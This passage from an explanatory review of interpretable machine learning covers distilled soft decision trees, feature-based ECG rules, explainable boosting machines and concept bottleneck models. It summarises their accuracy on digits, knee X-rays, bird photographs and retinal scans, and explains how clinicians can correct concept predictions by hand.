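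Instead of training greedily, as CART does, Frosst and Hinton fixed the size of the tree and adjusted all its weights together by gradient descent, to minimise

−Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ,

where T_k is the target probability of digit k. (The paper prints an extra logarithm around the sum, which would be undefined because the sum is negative. The formula here follows the paper's description in words.) Training tended to stall when a node sent almost every image the same way, so they added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. The penalty halves with each level, because a node near the bottom may have good reason to split its images unevenly.

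For each prediction, the tree uses only the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to cover every node.

The tree, with a depth of eight, reached at most 94.45% accuracy on MNIST when trained on the labels. A network with two convolutional layers reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then used distillation, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one. They replaced each label with a mixture of the label and the network's predicted probabilities. These probabilities may indicate that a badly written 3 resembles an 8, which the label alone does not. The distilled tree reached 96.76%, about halfway between the other two results.

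This tree is large and hard to read. It has 255 nodes with 784 weights each, almost 200,000 in total, and a single path involves 6,272 of them. A reader can view each node's weights as a picture, and some of these pictures make sense. In a smaller tree of depth four, one node separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. But in an MNIST tree from *Deep Trees*, the weights near the top form no specific shape and are mostly concentrated in a ring-like area.

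Later soft trees are more accurate on digits. The version in *Deep Trees* with linear leaves averages 97.64% accuracy at depth four without distillation, better than Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree of depth eight. On CIFAR-10, however, the same design averages 47.18% at depth four and 52.79% at depth ten, where the tree has at least 6.3 million weights.

Liu and colleagues distilled their network into ordinary trees, which test one pixel per split. For each image, they trained CART to predict all ten of the scores that the network converts into probabilities. The tree then chooses the digit with the highest predicted score. Distillation raised accuracy by one to three points at each depth, but the distilled tree of depth ten still made more than ten times as many errors as the network. Srinivas and Sheet (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Convolutional Neural Networks through Feature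 Map Transformation*, report trees that match a network on three collections of small medical images, but those trees take the network's final features as input instead of pixels. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a fast algorithm for turning networks into trees, but the algorithm likewise uses a network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

### Algorithm, size and input

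Better training improves CART's poor results only slightly when the tree still tests one pixel at a time. Zharmagambetov and colleagues used tree alternating optimization (TAO), which takes a complete tree and repeatedly improves groups of nodes while holding the rest fixed. Starting from CART's trees on MNIST pixels, TAO raised accuracy from 88.05% to 88.52% with the same average number of leaves.

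Oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of many inputs, gave a larger gain. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also trained both kinds of tree on 800 features from LeNet5, an early convolutional network. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the two kinds of input have almost the same number of values.

| TAO tree | On 784 pixels | On 800 network features |
|---|---|---|
| One input per split | 88.52%, 900 leaves | 93.52%, 484 leaves |
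| Weighted sum per split | 94.74%, 178 leaves | 98.22%, 167 leaves |

Changing only the input removes 44% of the first tree's errors, changing only the splits removes 54%, and making both changes removes 84%. So on digits, the input and the form of the model contribute about equally to the gap. The comparison favours the network features somewhat, because LeNet5 had learned to process images before the trees received its output.

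Single trees also lose accuracy on tabular data. On the Letter dataset, which describes capital letters by 16 numerical attributes, CART reached 86% accuracy with more than 900 leaves, while Frosst and Hinton's group of networks reached 95.9%. In *Deep Trees*, CART predicted death in intensive care from 14 risk factors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.674, compared with 0.751 for XGBoost. Some of the accuracy loss on images therefore comes from using a single tree, and a better glass-box model might avoid that part.

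Accuracy on photographs depends heavily on whether the model can use the layout of the pixels. When *Deep Trees* replaced the weighted sum at each node with a small convolution, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.29% to 68.64%. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) uses a large convolutional network to generate a separate linear model for each image. These linear models averaged 87.49% on CIFAR-10 over five runs, compared with 88.76% for the ordinary network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

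A weighted sum of raw pixels can be almost as accurate as a deep network if the weights change from image to image. But the network that generates the weights is still opaque, so a user can see how much each pixel counted in an image but not why it received that weight. *ECG-IMN* (2026) extends the design to heart recordings.

An oblique tree from *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) offers the best compromise between size and accuracy among the trees that read pixels. It has 33 nodes, 16 of them splits, and its error on MNIST is about 10%. Its weights show which strokes distinguish a 4 from a 9. A larger tree of 75 nodes has an error of 5.69%. *GradTree* (2023), which presents a newer way to train trees with one input per split, argues that such splits are much easier to interpret than oblique ones. That advantage mostly disappears on images, because a single pixel means little.

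### From ECG samples to a readable rule

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several channels, called leads. A standard recording has 12 leads and lasts ten seconds, which gives 30,000 numbers at 250 samples per second. An additive model of the raw samples would need 30,000 curves, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*. Each curve would show the effect of the voltage in one lead at one moment, such as 3.2 seconds into the recording. That voltage has no fixed meaning because the same moment can fall at any point in a heartbeat.

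For many purposes, a programmer can write formulas that turn the samples into curated features. According to *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026), this work began in the 1970s with rules for finding the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main pumping chambers, the ventricles, contract. A simple program for one lead could work as follows:

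1. Subtract each sample from the next one and square the result. The QRS complex is steep, so it stands out from the slower waves around it.
2. Average these squares over a short moving window, mark every stretch above a threshold, and take the highest sample in each stretch as the peak of a heartbeat.
3. Subtract each peak's position from the next and multiply by 4 milliseconds, the time between samples. The result is the RR interval, the time between two beats.
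4. Measure how long each QRS complex lasts.

The table shows the result for the first 4.4 seconds of an invented recording.

| Beat | Peak at sample | RR interval | QRS duration | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | 88 ms | none |
| 2 | 300 | 800 ms | 88 ms | normal |
| 3 | 500 | 800 ms | 88 ms | normal |
| 4 | 620 | 480 ms | 144 ms | premature, ventricular |
| 5 | 900 | 1,120 ms | 88 ms | normal |
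| 6 | 1,100 | 800 ms | 88 ms | normal |

The rule classifies a beat as premature if its RR interval is less than 80% of the median interval (640 ms here). If the QRS complex also lasts at least 120 ms, the rule classifies the beat as starting in the ventricles. A cardiologist can check both conditions against the trace. Starting the recording 50 samples later would have moved every peak to a different column of the raw data but left the intervals the same.

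The rule depends on the program detecting the peaks correctly. If it mistook a burst of noise at sample 400 for a heartbeat, it would split one interval of 800 ms into two of 400 ms and report two extra premature beats. *Deep Neural Network Architectures* lists interpretability, short training times and good results on small samples as advantages of such features, but says that they generalise poorly and perform badly on complex waveforms.

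Neural networks can also measure named ECG features. *ECGXtract* (2025) trains a separate network for each feature and, for features that describe the whole recording, reports an average correlation of 0.80 with the true values. Accuracy dropped notably when one network predicted many features at once. A readable rule that used these measurements would inherit their errors.

In *Heart Rate Classification in ECG Signals Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2025), LightGBM classified heartbeats with an F1 score of 0.94 using RR intervals and other computed features, while convolutional networks reached 0.85. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found.) But the networks were given images computed from individual beats, which don't include the time since the previous beat. LightGBM is also opaque, so the result supports using computed features but doesn't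 show how accurate a readable rule could be.

Structural heart disease, which covers faults in the valves, muscle and chambers of the heart, has no known formula for detecting it from an ECG, and its traces there may be too subtle for a cardiologist to see. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a neural network to estimate the probability of each of 71 conventional ECG diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation. An additive model then predicts structural heart disease from those probabilities, with one curve for each.

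The model was tested on a benchmark of more than 80,000 ECGs paired with heart ultrasounds. Compared with the best earlier deep network, it raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.98% and the F1 score by 1.41%. These are relative gains, so an area of 0.800 would become about 0.808. The model was still slightly ahead when trained on only 30% of the data. However, its first stage had already been trained on other ECG recordings and on a separate dataset with labels for the 71 diagnoses, so the additive form alone may not explain the gain.

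### Explainable boosting machines on computed image features

The same approach can work on images with a simple, known structure. In *Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data*, Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues (2023) classified 3,091 images of ultracold atom clouds, in which a dark dip marks a solitary wave, to tell complete waves from partial ones and from vortices. For each image, their program applies wave-shaped filters of different sizes, keeps the one with the strongest response, and records its position and the strength of the response in each of four quadrants. The EBM then takes a short table of these numbers as input.

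| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EBM on the filter features | 84.8% |
| EBM with added features for pairs of quadrants | 88.0% |
| EBM with pair features and measurements from a physics formula | 92.8% |
| Convolutional network | 86.9% |
| Autoencoder with a neural network classifier | 91.9% |

The first EBM's heatmaps showed that the balance between quadrants mattered for vortices, so the team added the pair features, which compare quadrants. Rudin expects this kind of improvement from readable models.

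Overall accuracy is misleading here because only 66 of the images show vortices, and a model that always answered "complete wave" would score 72%. The best EBM found 44.5% of the vortices, while the autoencoder model found 96.6% but with more false alarms. The networks were kept small because there was little data. *Automation of Quantum Dot Measurement Analysis via Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), which also applies EBMs to physics images, identifies converting an image into a usable list of features as the main difficulty.

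### Explainable boosting machines with hundreds of terms

An EBM becomes hard to read when it has many inputs, even if each input is meaningful. The finished model has at least one curve per input, whether or not the input is useful. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, remove the less useful terms after training. They treat the output of each curve or heatmap fⱼ as a new input and use the LASSO to give it a weight βⱼ. For a numerical outcome, the method minimises

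Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outcome for case i, and a larger λ removes more terms. They allow no negative weights, because a negative weight would turn a curve upside down.

The first example predicts how fast amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves, will progress. The data have 1,822 cases and 369 inputs. The full EBM had 379 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs, and a mean squared error of 0.265. The LASSO kept 19 terms with little change in the error.

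Nineteen terms are few enough to look through, but to understand the effect of one variable, Onset.Delta, a reader has to combine ten heatmaps. That variable's own curve dropped out, while all ten pair terms survived and each includes it.

The second example predicts which of an insurer's customers hold a caravan policy. The model shrank from 95 terms to 12, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.755 to 0.728. However, the smaller model's 800 highest-ranked customers included 134 policyholders, compared with 131 for the full model. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they chose λ on the same test data they used to measure performance. The smaller models may therefore do somewhat worse on new data.

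Both examples use tables in which many columns add little, which is not true of pixels or sensor samples. Even if the LASSO again removed 95% of the terms without losing accuracy, an additive model of a ten-second ECG would still have 1,500 curves.

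## Predicting human-annotated features first

When no programmer can write a formula for a feature, the first stage of a two-stage design can learn to recognise it from images that people have labelled.

### Attribute-based classifiers

Computer vision researchers built two-stage systems of this kind before deep networks became standard, and called the intermediate features attributes. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise kinds of animal missing from the training images. It relied on a table from older psychology research showing how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind of animal. Suppose the training images include horses, tigers and pandas but no zebras. The first stage can learn hooves from the horses, stripes from the tigers and black-and-white colouring from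 the pandas. The table lists all three attributes for zebras, so the system can recognise a zebra.

The table also saves a lot of labelling. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), a page from the Austrian research institute ISTA, describes a collection of 30,475 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. The table needs only 4,250 values, 85 for each kind, whereas labelling every picture would take about 2.6 million. But every picture of a species gets the same attributes, whatever it shows.

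In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Farhadi, Endres and colleagues paid online workers to label individual objects instead. They collected 64 attributes, such as "has wheel" and "is furry", for roughly 12,000 objects of twenty kinds. Their program described each object with 9,751 numbers for its colours, textures and edges, predicted the attributes from those numbers, and then predicted the object's name from the attributes.

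They ran into two problems that still affect two-stage designs. One was that the list of attributes left out information needed for the decision. A cat and a dog can share every listed attribute, and even when a naive Bayes classifier used the workers' own labels instead of predictions, it told the classes apart with only 74% accuracy. Farhadi and colleagues therefore added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each separating a few randomly chosen groups of objects. These make the classes easier to separate, but people cannot interpret them.

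An attribute classifier can also learn the wrong thing. Nearly all the wheels in the training pictures were surrounded by metal, so a wheel classifier could learn to detect metal and then fail on a wooden carriage. In a new set of pictures, the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.17 for the true labels but 0.56 for the predictions. Farhadi and colleagues reduced the correlation between predictions to 0.28 by using only input features that distinguish, for example, cars with visible wheels from cars without.

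End-to-end networks, which learn to map pixels directly to answers, soon became more accurate than attribute-based systems. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write that this led people to see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in terms of concepts. The paper tests whether the trade-off persists when the first stage is a modern deep network.

### The concept bottleneck model

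A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here x is the raw input, a list of d numbers such as pixel values. The first stage g turns x into k scores, one for each named concept, and the second stage f turns those scores into the answer ŷ. The name "bottleneck" refers to the narrow point between the stages, where all the information that f has about the image must pass through the k scores.

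Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its inner layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a training penalty for any difference between the output of unit j and the annotated value of concept j. Each training example therefore needs the image x, its concept annotations c and the correct answer y. After training, the model needs only the image to make a prediction.

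The definition does not require f to be readable, since a deep network that takes the k scores as input also fits the formula. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes f as typically linear or monotonic, so raising a concept's score always moves the answer in the same direction. Whether a person can follow such a model from the concepts onward depends on f, so one has to check f in each case.

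### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two stages. In the formulas below, L_Y measures how far a predicted answer is from the correct one, and L_C does the same for a single concept. The index i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts.

In independent training, each stage learns without the other. The first stage minimises its errors on the concepts,

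Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ),

and the second stage minimises its errors on the answer when it receives the annotators' concepts:

Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

The second stage learns from a table of curated features, as the sleep apnea score does. Once in use, it receives g's predictions instead, which look different. For example, annotators may record a bone spur as 0, 1 or 2, while g returns 1.4.

Sequential training removes this mismatch. The first stage learns exactly as before and then stays fixed while the second stage learns from its predictions:

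Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where ĝ is the finished first stage. The second stage can then adapt to the first stage's weaknesses. If ĝ often mistakes a shadow for a bone spur, f can give that score less weight.

Joint training adjusts both stages at the same time to minimise a combined total:

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

In joint training, the second stage again learns from predicted concepts, but errors in the final answer also change how g computes them. λ sets the weight of the concept errors. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows, and becomes ordinary end-to-end training when λ reaches zero, because the concept labels no longer have any effect. With a small λ, the first stage can improve the answer by encoding extra information in the concept scores, a problem known as leakage.

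For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy also depends on the form of the scores passed to f. A network first computes a logit, the logarithm of the odds, and then converts it into a probability. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.99 to a logit of about 4.6. In sequential and joint training, Koh and colleagues connect f to the logits because training through the probabilities gave worse accuracy.

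### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

The X-ray task is to grade osteoarthritis of the knee. The data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. There are 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. Koh and colleagues used 21,340 observations for training, 3,709 for validation and 11,320 for testing, and kept each patient in only one of the three sets.

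Radiologists grade these X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale from 0 to 4. The team merged the two lowest grades because the concept annotations could not separate them for most knees, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight of the eighteen concepts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and including them made the grades less accurate. The remaining ten describe bone spurs in four places, bone hardening (sclerosis) in the same four places, and joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee.

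The bird task is to identify which of 200 species appears in a photograph. Each of the 11,788 photographs has 312 yes-or-no attributes labeled by crowdworkers who were not bird experts. These labels are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. They then kept only the 112 attributes that apply to at least ten species.

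All photographs of a species therefore share the same concepts, as with the table of animal attributes. The label "black wing" applies even when the wing is out of view or a female or young bird has a different colour. The X-ray concepts are more informative about individual cases because two knees with the same grade can have different annotations.

Both first stages started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The X-ray model used a ResNet-18 and the bird model used an Inception-v3. The end-to-end baselines used the same networks. In the joint models, λ was 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

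In the table of results, errors on X-rays are root-mean-square errors, measured in grades for the task and in standard deviations for the concepts. A model that always predicted the average would therefore score about 1 on the concepts. Errors on birds are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
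| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end, same layers | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| End-to-end, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | not measured | 17.3% | not measured |
| End-to-end, concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | not given | 16.2% | not given |

On X-rays, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. The sequential and joint models have about 5% lower error than the end-to-end network, and the independent model matches it to within the variation between training runs. This is a favourable test, however, because radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade.

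On birds, the bottleneck does reduce accuracy. The joint model makes 14% more errors than the end-to-end network with the same layers, and the independent and sequential models make almost 40% more. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models competitive, which fits the X-ray results better than the bird results. The first stage gets 3.4% of the 112 concepts wrong, so the second stage receives an average of about four wrong concepts per photograph.

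The most accurate bird model is the end-to-end network that predicts the concepts as an extra task. Its drawback is that its species prediction does not depend on its concept predictions. Both come from the same inner layers, but changing a concept score by hand leaves the predicted species unchanged. A user who reads the predicted concepts therefore cannot tell whether any of them affected the answer.

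Koh and colleagues measured the end-to-end network's concept errors by training linear models afterwards to recover each concept from its inner layers. These errors are clearly higher than those of the bottleneck models. The inner layers of a network trained without concept labels therefore do not represent the concepts in a form that a linear model can recover well. Even where a linear model succeeds, there is no obvious way to change the inner layers so that one concept changes and the others stay the same.

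### Which second stages a person can read

The bird model's second stage is a single linear layer, the same mathematical form as logistic regression. It scores each species using a separate set of 112 weights and picks the species with the highest total. A person can follow this calculation for one bird, as a doctor can follow the sleep apnea score, although the table is much longer. To see why the model chose one crow over another, the reader has to compare two columns of 112 weights. The second stage is transparent in form but far from sparse, with 22,400 weights in total.

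The X-ray model's second stage is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 3,150 weights. It has only ten inputs, and a person can explore it by changing one input at a time, but it is not a glass box because nobody can follow the calculation.

Koh and colleagues also tried a linear second stage on the X-rays, with only ten weights and a constant. It graded knees about as accurately as the small, opaque network. This result matters more for the glass-box question than the main X-ray results do, because it shows that the second stage can be made readable with little loss of accuracy. However, the linear version did worse at handling corrections to the concepts.

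### Amount of training data and changed backgrounds

The sequential bottleneck model also needed fewer X-rays for training. With about a quarter of the data, it was roughly as accurate as the end-to-end network trained on all of it. However, each X-ray in the bottleneck's training set has eleven labels (ten concepts and the grade), so a quarter of the X-rays carry almost three times as many labels as the full set with grades alone. Koh and colleagues suggest this can still be a good exchange in medicine, because a doctor already looking at an image can add annotations cheaply, while a new image may require an invasive or expensive procedure.

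On bird images, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the end-to-end network only when training data were scarce. The independent and sequential models were less accurate at every size of training set.

A simplified theoretical case helps to explain when concepts save data. Suppose that the inputs follow a normal distribution, that the concepts are linear functions of the inputs plus noise of variance σ_C², and that the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². Koh and colleagues compare an independent bottleneck with a direct linear regression, and look at how much each one's error exceeds the lowest possible error. With enough examples, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess to the direct model's excess is at most

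((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and answer noise with four times the variance of the concept noise, the bound is 0.21, so the bottleneck has at most about a fifth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to 0.51, and it approaches 1 as the concepts get noisier. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and people can annotate them reliably. The real models are not linear, so the formula is only a guide.

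Another experiment tested whether concepts make a model less dependent on irrelevant details. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. They matched each species with one kind of background in the training images, then shuffled the pairings for the test images. All robins might appear against the sky in training, for example, and on grass in testing.

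The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The three concept-based models had concept errors of about 7%. They did better because many species share each concept. During training, a single kind of background perfectly predicts a bird's species, but black wings appear in front of many different backgrounds, so no single background predicts them well.

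Even so, the bottleneck models got almost half of the birds wrong. For the independent and sequential models, that was about twice the error rate on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues also caution that the benefit depends on which concepts the designers choose and on what changes between training and use. For example, if all black-winged birds had appeared against the same background, the models' predictions of that concept would have become unreliable.

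### Correcting a concept by hand

The second stage depends only on the concept scores, so a person can replace one of them with their own value and see how the prediction changes. This is called an intervention. The example below uses an invented X-ray and an invented linear second stage. It leaves out seven of the ten concepts because their scores are zero.

| | Weight | Predicted score | Score after correction |
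|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing, inner side | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bone spur, inner thigh bone | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bone spur, inner shin bone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.1 | | |
| **Predicted grade** | | **1.75** | **1.15** |

1. The first stage computes the ten concept scores from the image.
2. The second stage multiplies each score by its weight and adds the constant, which gives 1.75. The nearest grade is 2.
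3. A radiologist compares the scores with the X-ray. She sees that the supposed spur on the thigh bone is an artefact of the image, so she changes its score from 2.0 to 0.
4. The second stage repeats its calculation with the corrected score and returns 1.15, which is closest to grade 1.

The first stage does not run again, so the other nine scores stay the same. If the artefact had also raised the shin bone score, the radiologist would have to correct that score separately.

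The comparison also explains the prediction by showing that the model would have predicted a lower grade without the supposed spur. This describes the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Removing the swelling would not cure the joint, but correcting a wrong score for swelling can improve the prediction because swelling is still evidence of the disease.

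Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist to measure the effect on accuracy. A program replaced predicted concepts with the annotated values from the dataset, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on the validation set. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

The training regime affected how much the corrections helped. With all ten concepts replaced, the independent model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly worse than the sequential and joint models without corrections. Its second stage had been trained on annotated concepts, so the corrected values were the same kind of input it had learned from. The other two had learned from predicted concepts, which have a different distribution. In a joint X-ray model with λ reduced to 0.01, corrections slightly raised the error because the concept scores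 no longer matched the concepts closely.

Corrections also helped less when the second stage was linear, even though its accuracy without them was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The finding comes from one dataset, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a readable second stage so that doctors can correct its inputs.

The simulation probably overstates what a radiologist would achieve. Apart from joint-space narrowing, the study's radiologists annotated the concepts only for participants who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. Pierson and colleagues, who prepared the data, set everyone else's missing values to zero. A block of zeros can therefore indicate a low grade, and the program supplied those zeros as corrections. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies with people could show that a radiologist and a model do better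 together than either alone.

In the sequential and joint versions of the bird model, the second stage takes logits, and certainty that a wing is black would correspond to an infinite logit. To intervene, the team instead used the 95th percentile of the training values for a concept that is present and the 5th percentile for one that is absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who looks at a wing can name its colour without being asked about each possible colour.

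The corrections substantially improved species identification, but the gain became large only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts. One reason is that it chose the groups at random, so many corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question. The independent model again gained the most. A joint model that passes probabilities instead of logits to the second stage also responded better to corrections than the ordinary joint model, but its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

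The bird results are also optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the corrected values are those of the species as a whole and the simulated expert never makes a mistake. However, the program set the concepts for parts hidden in a photograph to zero, so the corrections did not rely on information the photograph lacked.

### A tissue map of the retina

The intermediate result can be a map rather than a short list of concepts. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system developed by DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its first stage turns an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with near-infrared light, into a labelled map of the eye.

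The first network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy layers, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. It was trained on 877 scans. Eye specialists outlined the tissues by hand on only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which cut the work to the equivalent of about 21 complete scans.

The second network uses the map to recommend one of four actions: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only. It also estimates the probability of each of ten further diagnoses. It was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. To reduce errors, the system runs five versions of each network and averages the 25 resulting predictions. Where the five maps differ, a doctor can see that the scan is ambiguous.

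De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients. They took the correct referral from each patient's later medical records, which neither the system nor the human experts could see. The system was wrong in 5.5% of cases. Using the scan alone, the two best retina specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases, not significantly different from the system, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and notes on the patient, five of the eight came close to the system's accuracy and three were still significantly worse. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

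The team also trained an end-to-end version of the second network, which goes from the raw scan to the referral. Its error was the same 5.5%, so using the map did not change accuracy on this task, although making the map required the extra work of outlining tissues.

The advantage of the map became clear when De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on scans from another manufacturer's device, which look quite different. At first the system was wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients, because the first network misread the images as showing extra layers of the retina. De Fauw and colleagues then retrained the first network with 152 outlined scans from the new device and left the second network unchanged. The error fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. Five retina specialists, who had access to the clinical notes, were wrong in 1.7% to 3.4% of the same cases.

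The repair needed no new scans with known diagnoses, because the second network uses only tissue labels, which mean the same thing on every device. In a smaller trial with a third scanner, the repair worked less well, and retraining with six outlined scans reduced the error from 16.4% to 9.8%.

The second stage of this system is itself a deep neural network. Its input is a tissue map, a grid of 300 by 350 by 43 points (about 4.5 million), each with a tissue label. A doctor can compare the map with the scan and reject a recommendation based on an inaccurate map, but cannot follow how the network gets from the map to "urgent referral".

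A readable second stage would need a short table of values computed from the map, such as the volume of fluid under the retina. The system's viewer already displays such volumes. For two findings, drusen (small deposits under the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a thin layer of scar tissue on top of it), the study scores a scan by measured volume alone, which is in effect a one-line rule. The network produces the scores for the other diagnoses. De Fauw and colleagues add that a map with one label per point may omit information needed for other diseases.

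### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical studies keep the two-stage structure but vary in how much of the decision a person can read. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) follows Koh and colleagues' bird model in its first stage, using an Inception-v3 to predict whether each clinical concept is present. One of the study's models, XpertXAI, then predicts the disease from these concepts using learned decision rules that a person can read.

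However, the explanation XpertXAI gives its users lists only the two concepts with the highest predicted probabilities, not those rules. A concept can be almost certainly present and still have no effect on the diagnosis, while a less certain one determines which rule applies. Reading the second stage would show which concepts affected the diagnosis, which is the reason for making it transparent.

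Setting a concept to zero is another way to find out whether it matters. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* applies this test to a model that classifies polyps seen through an endoscope. The model's F1 score was 93.79%, and zeroing one concept at a time changed it by −0.80 to +0.40 percentage points. The largest drop, for "necrotic or darkened tissue areas", had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, so it is hard to distinguish from no effect.

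The study interprets this as a sign that the model combines many concepts, as endoscopists do, but we would also expect this if the concepts largely duplicate one another. In either case, a doctor who corrects a single concept would probably rarely change the diagnosis. The study also warns that zeroing a concept gives the second stage an input unlike anything in its training data.

Annotation is especially valuable and difficult for rare diseases. In *A concept-based interpretable model for the diagnosis of choroid neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to tumours of the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. These tumours affect about five people in a million. The team gathered images from more than 750 patients over 18 years and used specialists' knowledge for the concepts.

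For most hospitals, the main obstacle is the cost of annotation, since every training image needs concept labels as well as a diagnosis. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) uses mammograms and lung nodules to test a way of training with fewer concept labels. In its tests, the share of patients with annotated concepts ranges from none to all.

For patients without annotations, the method relies on what clinicians know about each diagnosis. If they know that 60% of malignant masses have a spiky outline, training pushes the share of malignant masses predicted to have one towards 60%, without specifying which masses have it. The second stage also starts from weights that reflect clinical knowledge rather than from random weights.

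When at most 20% of the patients had annotations, this model detected the concepts better than a standard concept bottleneck model, and its diagnoses were close in accuracy to those of opaque models. Most of the improvement in concept detection came from the starting weights of the second stage. In the same study, vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, could not reliably identify the fine details of individual tumours when given no examples of the task.

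## Obtaining features without human annotation

A concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept in every training image. The 11,788 bird photographs, with 312 attributes each, need about 3.7 million labels. ImageNet has some 1.3 million training images, and one bottleneck for its 1,000 classes uses 4,505 concepts, so labelling them all by hand would take almost six billion judgements. Medical tasks usually involve fewer concepts, but often only specialists can label them. Most alternatives to hand labelling take the labels from models already trained on captioned images. The alternative closest to ordinary annotation still relies on people, but requires much less work from them.

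### Concept directions inside a trained network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished network and leave its encoder unchanged. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and they look for a direction in that space that corresponds to each concept:

1. For a concept such as "stripes", collect images that show it and images that don't. They can come from any dataset, and 50 pairs per concept were enough.
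2. Run the images through the encoder and fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The vector cᵢ at right angles to the boundary is the concept's direction.
3. Score a new image x by how far its encoder output f(x) extends in that direction: ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖².
4. Train a sparse linear model to predict the answer from the scores. This step needs only the ordinary task labels.

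A model for separating malignant from benign skin lesions used eight concepts taken from a different collection of skin images. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963. On the bird task, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to perform similarly.

The method can only find what the encoder already represents. When Koh and colleagues used a similar method to read the knee X-ray concepts out of an ordinary network, the average correlation with the true values was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a trained bottleneck. A small set of examples can also skew the boundary. If most of the striped examples are zebras on grass, the direction for "stripes" may partly detect grass.

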